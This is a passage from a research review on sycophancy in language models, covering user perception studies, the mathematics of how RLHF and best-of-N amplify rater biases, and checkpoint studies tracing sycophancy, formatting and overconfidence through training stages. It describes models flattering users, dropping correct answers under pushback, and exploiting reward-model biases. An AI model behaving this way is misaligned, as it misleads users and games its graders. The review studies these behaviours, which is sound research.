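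For years, research on sycophancy mostly left users out. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measured sycophancy and found that none of the studies in their sample examined how people perceive sycophantic answers. A typical study added an opinion or a persona to the prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed. One study used crowdworkers, but they assessed the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't measure people's perceptions should use a term such as "agreeableness bias", because "sycophancy" implies that a person is being flattered.

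More recent studies have found that people are good at recognising sycophancy when asked about it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. The difference was large for uncritical agreement and obsequiousness but much smaller for excitement.

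People may be less alert to sycophancy when nobody points it out. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research considered the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI equally objective, according to Stanford (2026). Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Someone can know that chatbots flatter people and still believe one that takes their side in a quarrel.

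People can also notice flattery without resenting it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic AI, well above the third expected by chance, but 45% preferred one of the alternatives. Those who picked the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say it had given the most useful advice.

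The amount of flattery also seems to matter. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used hidden instructions to make objective, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and compared them with the ordinary model. After a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the objective version was 82% accurate, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and in another, 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

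People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. Each version had only about 50 participants per study, so the researchers could have missed small differences. These results suggest that the ordinary model was already agreeable enough for most people, and that a developer would gain little approval by making it more agreeable and could lose some by making it more accurate under pressure.

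This seems at odds with what people say they want when they aren't mid-conversation. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey of what people expect from AI, in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Different people answered the survey and rated the objective version, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. The ratings could also reflect the objective version's manner, though it was instructed to remain respectful.

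A better test would compare the same person's judgement of an answer before and after they learn the truth. If people lowered their ratings of agreeable mistakes once they knew the right answer, a developer who trained on the first ratings would be training on preferences that its users would withdraw. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered for May 2026, respondents answer multiple-choice questions, report what they believe about an AI's answer, and rate that answer from zero to five stars. They have an incentive to base the rating on the kind of answer they would want from an assistant. Comparing their beliefs with their ratings can show whether people give high ratings to answers they doubt.

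### When the rater wrote the prompt

The GPT-4o episode suggests that feedback from users could produce more sycophancy than feedback from paid strangers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) propose a reason in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The paper mostly proves when training will increase a preference for agreement that already exists in the ratings, but it also discusses where that preference comes from. Raters may find a supportive answer kinder, even if they don't share the user's view. Or they may favour answers that match their own beliefs, which will look like a preference for agreeing with the user whenever the user shares those beliefs.

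If the second cause matters much, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person always shares the user's belief. Suppose 20% of people hold some misconception. Raters who hold it pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and raters who don't pick it 30% of the time. When users who hold the misconception rate the answers to their own prompts, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. When strangers rate the same answers, it wins

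$$0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.3=0.40,$$

or 40%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to the users' choices would score agreement about 1.4 points above correction. One fitted to the strangers' choices would score it about 0.4 points below. The same answers and the same population would thus produce graders that push a policy in opposite directions.

Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on authors' ratings yields more sycophantic models than training on independent ratings. If they are right, replacing paid raters with users would bring the grader's preferences closer to what users like in the moment, but could move them further from what is good for users. It would also make the explanations in this report harder to tell apart, because a model trained on authors' ratings is rewarded for pleasing people like the user. We would expect it to flatter whether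 it was tracking its grader or its user. When strangers supply the ratings, a model that tracks its grader is more likely to behave differently from one that tracks its user.

The paper doesn't test the conjecture, because its experiments measure how existing reward models score agreement and correction without varying who rated the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of three collections offers some indirect support. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Across all claims, though, the preference was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose answers as if the requests were their own. The collections also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

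Cheng and colleagues' experiments mildly suggest the opposite. People rated affirming replies 0.64 and 0.90 points higher in quality, on a seven-point scale, when they imagined being in somebody else's dispute, but only 0.46 points higher when the conflict was their own. A personal stake evidently doesn't always make people like agreement more. But people read a single written reply about the imagined disputes and had a live conversation about the real ones, which may explain the difference.

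Researchers could settle the question by having a user and several strangers rate the same answers to the user's prompt, and recording what each of them believes. If raters mainly favour answers that match their own beliefs, strangers who share the user's misconception should like the agreeing answer about as much as the user does. If the user likes it much more than those strangers do, part of the user's preference must come from the pleasure of being told they are right.

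## How does training enlarge a small bias in the ratings?

Whether or not raters wrote the prompts, their preference for agreement is usually modest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the strongest overall preferences in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where people still chose the more agreeable of two answers only about 59% of the time. Training can turn a preference this small into something a model does almost every time, and Shapira and colleagues worked out the conditions under which this happens.

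### Reweighting the starting model

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model it started from. If training finds the best possible policy, the probability of each answer y to a given prompt is

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability under the starting model, r(y) is the reward model's score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. It equals one divided by the weight on the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty means a larger β. (Many papers use β for the weight itself.)

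The trained model is therefore the starting model with its answers reweighted. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 20 when β is 3.

To find out what this does to agreement, let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Write E for an average over the starting model's answers. The frequency of agreement is E[A] before training and E[A e^{βr}]/Z afterwards, and Z is the average weight, E[e^{βr}]. Subtracting one frequency from the other gives

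$$\text{change}=\frac{E[A\,e^{\beta r}]-E[A]\,E[e^{\beta r}]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when A and the weight tend to be high together. Agreement grows exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than its correcting ones. The same holds for lists, jargon, hedges or anything else we can measure in an answer.

For a feature that is either present or absent, we can write this in terms of odds:

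$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here $p$ is the starting frequency, $m_1$ is the average weight of the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average weight of the correcting ones.

Under weak optimisation, when β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average scores of the two groups. This is the mean-gap condition. A little training increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and reduces it if they score lower.

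### From 62% to 90%

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will score agreement higher by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. If every agreeing answer gets the same score and every correcting answer scores 0.5 lower, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$. The table applies this to a model that starts out agreeing with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and its last column repeats the calculation for a model that starts at 1%.

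| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 20.1 | 90% | 17% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. The multiplier is roughly the raters' odds of choosing agreement, 62 to 38, raised to the power β, so at β = 6 the policy changes as much as it would at β = 1 if raters had chosen agreement 95% of the time. The results would be the same if scores varied within each group, provided that they varied in the same way in both.

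A β of 6 isn't extreme in practice. Zhang and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.1 for DPO and an initial weight of 0.01 for reinforcement learning, which correspond to β values of 10 and 100. But a real training run usually stops long before it reaches the best policy for its β, so these values overstate how far the model moves. For instance, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the judges' instructions, a small model's sycophancy changed by only three points. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also found that preference training added little sycophancy in three families of open models. The formula gives the direction of the change, but only an idealised estimate of its size.

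### When the model already knows the answer

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and close to zero when it nearly always or nearly never agrees. A model that confidently answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, even when the user suggests another city, produces almost no agreeing answers for training to favour. Shapira and colleagues write that such confidence "effectively eliminates the amplification effect".

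This is true of weak optimisation but less so of strong optimisation. In the last column of the table, agreement rises by less than two points at β = 2, compared with 24 points for the model that started at 30%, but it reaches 17% at β = 6. Confidence in the right answer delays the growth of agreement, but doesn't prevent it unless the model never agreed at all to begin with.

The mean gap can also predict the wrong direction of change, because the weights grow exponentially with the score. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case where agreeing answers always score 1 and correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score very high. If one correction in twenty scores 5 and the rest score 0, the average correction scores only 0.25, so the mean-gap condition predicts more agreement. In a model that starts at 30% agreement, agreement does rise at first, to 33% at β = 0.3. But by β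 = 1, the high-scoring corrections have so much weight that agreement has fallen to 12%.

The reversal can also favour agreement. Suppose 90% of a model's agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so obsequious that they win only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the obsequious answers score so low that they pull agreement's average score slightly below correction's. Very weak training would reduce agreement a little. Once β passes about 0.1, agreement rises above its starting level, because the ordinary agreeing answers keep gaining weight while the obsequious ones lose less and less as they become rarer. A developer who compared only the average scores would miss this.

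### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N has its own version of the theorem. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The change in agreement is then

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,\,U^{N-1})$$

As N grows, $U^{N-1}$ becomes tiny for all but the highest-ranked answers, so the result depends on how common agreement is among those. Only the ranking of the answers has an effect, whereas in RLHF the size of the score differences also matters.

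This can make best-of-N very sensitive to a small bias. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly above every correcting one, the user would see a correction only when all N answers were corrections. If 30% of a model's answers agreed with the user, the user would see an agreeing answer 76% of the time with four draws and 94% with eight. In practice, scores also depend on many other qualities. If agreeing answers score 0.5 higher on average, but scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, even 16 draws raise agreement only to about 50%.

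### Does a reward model's tilt predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using trivia questions and common misconceptions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under a hidden instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, which ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

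The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, so the theory predicts that optimisation would make a policy less sycophantic on those prompts.

The 30–40% figure is rough. Besides differing in agreement, answers written under the two instructions may have differed in warmth, confidence and length, which the researchers didn't control for. Their list of prompts also includes 1,817 in which the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts counted towards the result, some of the preference for agreement was justified.

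The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model, which was not instructed to agree or correct. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This was expected, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But it does show that a tilt measured on staged answers carries over to answers a model gives without such instructions, so a developer could use the tilt to find problem prompts before training.

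Shapira and colleagues also compared this model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic overall. They set out to explain this pattern, but comparing one pair of models isn't enough to show that a biased reward caused it.

### A few hundred pairs are enough

The theory assumes the reward model is already biased. Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model biased, and how that affects a policy trained with it. They first removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored by GPT-4. A reward model trained on the rest scored an answer higher with a list than without one 51% of the time, and higher with bold text than without it 57.5% of the time.

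They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the formatted one won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for bold text rose to 88%. For lists, making 0.14% of the data biased pairs raised the preference to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. The added pairs probably had such a large effect because nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. In an ordinary dataset, formatted answers sometimes lose, so a few hundred biased pairs should matter less.

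Next, the researchers used a reward model with both biases to train a Llama model that rarely used bold text. They tried one round of DPO, three rounds of DPO with fresh answers each time, and PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
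| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Bold text grew from 0.4% to 26.9%, which shows that strong optimisation can make a feature common even if it starts out rare. The AlpacaEval scores also rose, so the models may have learned more than formatting. However, AlpacaEval's judge also tends to score bold text higher, and the correction for length doesn't remove that bias.

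Three rounds of DPO had a much larger effect than one, although both used the same number of prompts in total. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds and exploits a reward model's biases more efficiently when it keeps generating new answers. The KL penalty may also explain the difference. After each round, the researchers replaced the starting model in the penalty with the newly trained one, so the penalty no longer held the policy close to the original. Under the reweighting formula, three ideal rounds at β = 2 reweight each answer three times, which has the same effect as one round at β = 6. In the earlier example, agreement would rise from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%.

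The table doesn't show how much of the growth came from the added pairs, because the researchers did not report a matching run with the unmodified reward model. They made that comparison with another Llama model, which already used a lot of formatting. DPO increased its use of bold text and lists even when the reward model had been trained on data containing neither, though the added pairs generally made the increase larger. Best-of-N had a smaller effect on this model. Choosing from 256 answers with the doubly biased reward model raised bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

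A second study, on agreement, also suggests that removing the obvious examples of a feature from the data may not prevent its growth. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO made an OLMo 3 model more sycophantic even though the comparisons were neutral, with no visible preference for agreement, apparently because the model picked up the habit from a teacher model. Filtering out up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible had little effect. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, so much of it came from the contrast with the rejected answers.

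### Penalising one feature can enlarge another

If the reward favours agreement too much, an obvious remedy is to subtract something from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with constant scores, λ is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap exactly and leaves agreement at 30%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting policy stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The researchers didn't test the penalty in training. Training with it would require a program that recognises both a false belief and an endorsement of it, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

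*Reward Bias Substitution* describes another risk: penalizing one feature may enlarge a different one. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a newer Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each version four times. To measure confidence and accuracy, they asked the trained models trivia questions and had them state how likely their answers were to be right.

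| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length | Stated confidence | Trivia accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 tokens | 80% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 188 tokens | 82% | 52% | 0.30 |
| 8 | 170 tokens | 84% | 41% | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the models also became overconfident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed about where they had been before training, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause these problems. The penalty didn't affect accuracy on multiple-choice questions or clearly change sycophancy.

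Most of the overconfidence came from accuracy, which fell by 15 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only four. The size of that fall is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the heavier penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The penalty was also severe, so a milder one might do less harm. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of eight points in reward means that one answer would beat the other more than 99.9% of the time.

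The researchers think the length penalty redirected optimisation from length to confidence. Hedges make answers longer, and Fein and colleagues' tests had shown that this reward model penalises them. The covariance formula makes the explanation plausible, because a length penalty raises the weight of every feature that is common in short answers, including the absence of hedges. It doesn't explain as easily why the models got more trivia questions wrong. The researchers also didn't measure whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained models' more confident answers, so the experiment provides stronger evidence for the side effects than for their cause.

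A developer could easily miss such side effects. Developers usually test reward models on a fixed set of answers, but the effect of a correction depends on which features go together in the answers of the model being trained. A length penalty, for example, will favour bluntness or care depending on which is more common in that model's short answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed only on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four starting models for which the same correction gets identical test results, although training improves quality for two of them and reduces it for the other two.

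The researchers also found this problem in practice when they re-examined a published correction for length. Across all answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and for some reward models the correlation changed direction. Best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, so the second correlation is the one that affects what the user sees. To detect such problems, the researchers recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward model and measuring how its length, confidence and sycophancy change. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded without side effects.

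### Amplification without a picture of the grader

The formulas in Shapira and colleagues' derivation contain only the starting model's probabilities and the reward model's scores, with no term for any beliefs the model may have about who is scoring it. The change they describe could occur in a model that represented its grader or in one that had merely become more likely to produce whatever scored well.

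Best-of-N can enlarge a bias without changing the network. The model writes 16 answers just as it would without a reward model, and a separate program discards 15. The user may see far more agreement than before, even though what the model represents about its user and its grader stays the same.

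## Do these habits begin with feedback training?

A bias in a model's answers is evidence that the model tracks its grader only if grading caused the bias. Shapira and colleagues' theorem describes how training enlarges a tendency in the starting model, but it takes that tendency as given. If a model agreed with its users before anyone scored its answers, it can't have learned to do so from rewards.

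Researchers can check this because some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in training. A base model has been through pretraining only, and all later training, including SFT, is called post-training.

### Three families, stage by stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* followed three small open models from base model to release, using three tests of sycophancy. In the factual test, a user insists on a wrong answer to a maths or medical question, sometimes citing an invented paper, and the score is the share of these attempts that turn the model's right answer into a wrong one. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their beliefs before asking about a disputed issue, and the score is how often the model takes their side, where 50% is neutral. The social test measures how often the model's advice comforts users, avoids direct guidance or accepts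 their version of events.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Factual | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Factual | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
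| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average.

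The 92% figure somewhat overstates how much of Tülu 3's later tendency to side with users was in place after SFT, because a model that ignored its users would still score 50% on the opinion test. Measured from that 50% baseline, the share is 83%.

When OLMo 3 replied to people whom Reddit had judged to be in the wrong, preference training raised the share of comforting replies from 74% to 88%. It also raised the share that avoided direct guidance from 66% to 84% and lowered the share that accepted the person's version of events from 88% to 70%, but the social score leaves out these two changes. Preference training seems to have made the model gentler and vaguer, but also more likely to question what people told it.

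The largest late increase came after preference training. OLMo 3's opinion score rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in the final part of its training, which includes RLVR, and its score on the political questions rose from 75% to 93%. The researchers give no cause. A program that checks sums or code can't reward agreement about politics, so either that stage included another kind of reward or the increase was a side effect of training for something else. Tülu 3's score rose by only 1.5 points in its RLVR stage.

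### How far a claim moves a model

A model may stick to its answer because it gives the user's claim little weight, or because it was very sure of the answer to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated these two possibilities in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and its descendants. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" in front, and read off the probability of each letter. They define the push of a claim as

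$$\text{push}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_0(\text{own answer})}{p_0(\text{suggested answer})}}_{\text{lead before the claim}}-\underbrace{\log\frac{p_s(\text{own answer})}{p_s(\text{suggested answer})}}_{\text{lead after the claim}}$$

where $p_0$ is a probability without the claim and $p_s$ is a probability with it. The lead before the claim measures how firmly the model held its answer. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as that lead.

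Suppose a base model gives C a probability of 60% and B 20%, a log-odds lead of 1.1 for C. A claim that the answer is B, which shifts the log-odds by 2 toward B, makes the model switch. After post-training, the model might give C 95% and B 1%, a lead of 4.6, and the same shift would leave C ahead by 2.6. Counting changed answers would make the trained model look less sycophantic, although the claim moved both models equally far.

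Something like this happened in the real models. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy on most question sets changed by only a few points. When the claim came before the question, the trained models switched less often than their base models, although the claim influenced them no less.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. They deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind on four question sets, and the difference went in the same direction for the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases.

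"Deference" may be too strong a word for some of this. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, yet it had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. A network that predicts text would presumably learn that an answer someone has just mentioned is likely to come up again, especially if a professor mentioned it, and it could learn this without trying to please anyone. Larger base models also gave the professor's opinion more weight relative to the user's, which is easier to explain if they treat claims as evidence than if they are trying to please the user.

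### Giving way in conversation

The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues had the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. Only three base models could be tested this way, and they mostly kept their correct answers. All the post-trained models dropped correct answers more often. The released ones dropped more than half of their low-confidence correct answers, and between 6% and 52% of those in the most confident fifth.

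Naming an alternative was even more effective. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. The OLMo 2 models switched on all of their most confident answers. A model that treated the user's remark as evidence should switch less often on answers it was more confident in. Qwen2.5's released model did, switching on nearly all of its least confident answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones. Yao and colleagues describe the behaviour of most of the other models as compliance.

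Giving way was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although it looks more like something a model learns from its graders. Tülu 3 gave way most often at that stage and less often after preference training. In OLMo 2, giving way increased at every stage. So feedback training can strengthen or weaken the habit, but a model can acquire it before any grader has scored its answers.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

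Yao and colleagues trace the dispute to 2022, when Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues also found sycophancy in large base models from Google, and found that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, increased it. But that same year, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues linked the behaviour to raters' preference for agreement.

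Yao and colleagues think both sides were right about what they measured. Perez and colleagues put the user's opinion in the prompt, where base models defer, while many later studies challenged an assistant after it had answered. This difference explains a good deal, but not why nostalgebraist got a different result on the same kind of test. It also doesn't fully explain the results of Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* found that base models generally give in much less than trained models to misleading cues, including casual hints. If training makes models firmer, the trained models should have given in less. However, some of the study's cues were unlike a user's claim, such as worked examples with wrong answers or an invented earlier reply from the assistant.

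Base models in the factual test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* abandoned correct answers in 59–78% of attempts. The prompts explain much of the apparent conflict with Yao and colleagues. Every rebuttal in the test named a specific wrong answer, which Yao and colleagues found far more effective than plain doubt. When the user named an alternative, their Llama 3.1 base model switched on about half of questions, however strongly it had favored its own answer. The same base model, on which Tülu 3 is built, abandoned correct answers in 59% of attempts on the factual test.

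Half of the attempts in that test also came before the question, so they measured deference to a claim in the prompt, which both papers find in base models. In the other half, the prompt for base models ended with "Revised Answer:", a strong cue for a text predictor to change the answer. The high scores of base models on this test therefore don't show that they would back down in an ordinary conversation.

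### A habit from preference training that no grader asked for

The results for OLMo 3 conflict more sharply. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that, when faced with challenges like "Are you sure?" that name no alternative, the model gave up correct answers 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In the factual test, DPO added only 3.3 points. The challenges in that test were more elaborate, and the SFT model already gave way to 60% of them, so DPO may have had less left to add. The two papers agree that preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less sycophantic on these factual challenges.

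So preference training appears to have made OLMo 3 back down more often, but this doesn't seem to be because a grader favored agreement. For about half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write one answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the other. They always counted the large model's answer as better, without anyone comparing the two.

The large model happens to give in to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave up 35% of its correct answers. When they reversed the labels, so that the tiny model's answers always won, it gave up 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the more sycophantic the preferred teacher was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the student became.

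The preference data didn't visibly reward agreement either. When only one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the data would have expected training to make OLMo 3 correct users more often. A habit can therefore grow during preference training without reflecting anything a grader favoured.

### When is a base model really a base model?

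In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that most models gave way to users before post-training began, even in conversation. They showed each model a short confession, such as one from someone who had put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They then wrote the model's verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and had the user disagree. They measured the effect of this disagreement against that of a neutral remark. Between base model and release, the effect typically changed by about 11 percentage points, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

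This contradicts Yao and colleagues' finding about base models, but a model may abandon a verdict more readily if it never reached that verdict itself. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone.

Some base models are now also trained on many examples of an assistant following instructions, which gives them part of the training that SFT provides. In OLMo 3, the effect of the user's disagreement jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers began mixing instruction data into the later part of pretraining. Instruction data can't be the whole explanation, since Apertus 8B also had instruction-style text in its pretraining data, but the user's disagreement had little effect on it until SFT.

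Huang and Cai found that post-training had a clearer effect on which questions a model gives way on. On the peanut confession, a user's disagreement raised the chance that Hermes 3 would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own chat model, built on the same base model, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. In most lineages that went through SFT and then DPO, the SFT checkpoint predicted part of the released model's pattern and the DPO checkpoint predicted most of it. Preference training can therefore change which questions a model gives way on while leaving its average score almost the same, and the averages in the table above would not show this.

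### Could SFT carry raters' tastes?

If SFT produces much of the sycophancy, raters could still be indirectly responsible for it, for instance by writing the example answers themselves. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors both wrote examples and ranked the model's answers. Someone who rates warm, thorough answers highly will presumably write warm, thorough examples too, and a developer with similar tastes will keep them.

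The other route is through the frontier models that wrote a sizable portion of the SFT data behind SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Those models had been through preference training themselves. Raters may have shaped a reward model, which shaped a frontier model, whose answers a smaller model then imitated. The smaller model would show the raters' tastes after SFT, even though no grader had scored its own answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that it can't measure this influence. The OLMo 3 experiments suggest that imitation can pass on sycophancy in this way, since training the model only to copy the preferred answers also made it give in more often, though the increase was smaller than with DPO.

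*Don't Blame The Preferences* also searched the training data for sycophancy. It found a direction for sycophancy in a model's activations, much as Fein and colleagues had for length, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Average activation was broadly similar for SFT and preference data, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. In each family, the four datasets that activated the direction most were all SFT datasets.

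Much of this may not be sycophancy, though. The top dataset for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consisted of maths problems about invented people, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his three children to the swimming pool. Such problems leave little room for flattery, so the direction probably also responds to a cheerful, personal style. Preferred answers also scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, which is a reason not to rule out preference data as a cause.

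As a rough check on human tastes, the researchers scored pairs of replies that people had written on Reddit. The replies scored lower than both the SFT data and the preference data, and the more popular reply in each pair scored higher only 52–53% of the time. If the measure can be trusted, ordinary readers prefer this style only slightly, and the models' training data contains much more of it than people's own writing does. But human and machine prose differ in many other ways that could affect the scores.

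### Length, formatting and confidence

Sycophancy's early start doesn't tell us where the other habits come from. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, RLHF more than doubled the length of answers to general questions. Training with Zhang and colleagues' deliberately biased reward model made bold text common in a model that had hardly used it. The evidence for lists is less clear because that model already used them fairly often. Since the same model behaved so differently before and after training in these runs, the training signal explains the change much better than it explains most of the sycophancy scores.

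Confidence begins to grow before feedback training, at least in a model's internal probabilities. Yao and colleagues found that the gap between OLMo 2's top two answers widened at every stage of post-training. In Tülu 3, it widened during SFT and DPO and then levelled off. On a broad set of exam questions, the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 89% or more, but got only 57–71% of the questions right. Some of this excess confidence was present before raters could have rewarded a confident tone.

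The confidence a model states may have a different origin. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, stated confidence mostly clustered near the top of the scale only after feedback training, although their Llama model's was already that high on school maths problems before training.

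## Does amplification show that a model tracks its grader?

Whatever models pick up earlier, feedback training can make them write longer answers, use more bold text and claim more confidence. It is tempting to conclude that such a model has sided with its grader against its users. The argument has four premises:

1. Graders reward a feature, such as bold text.
2. Users don't want it.
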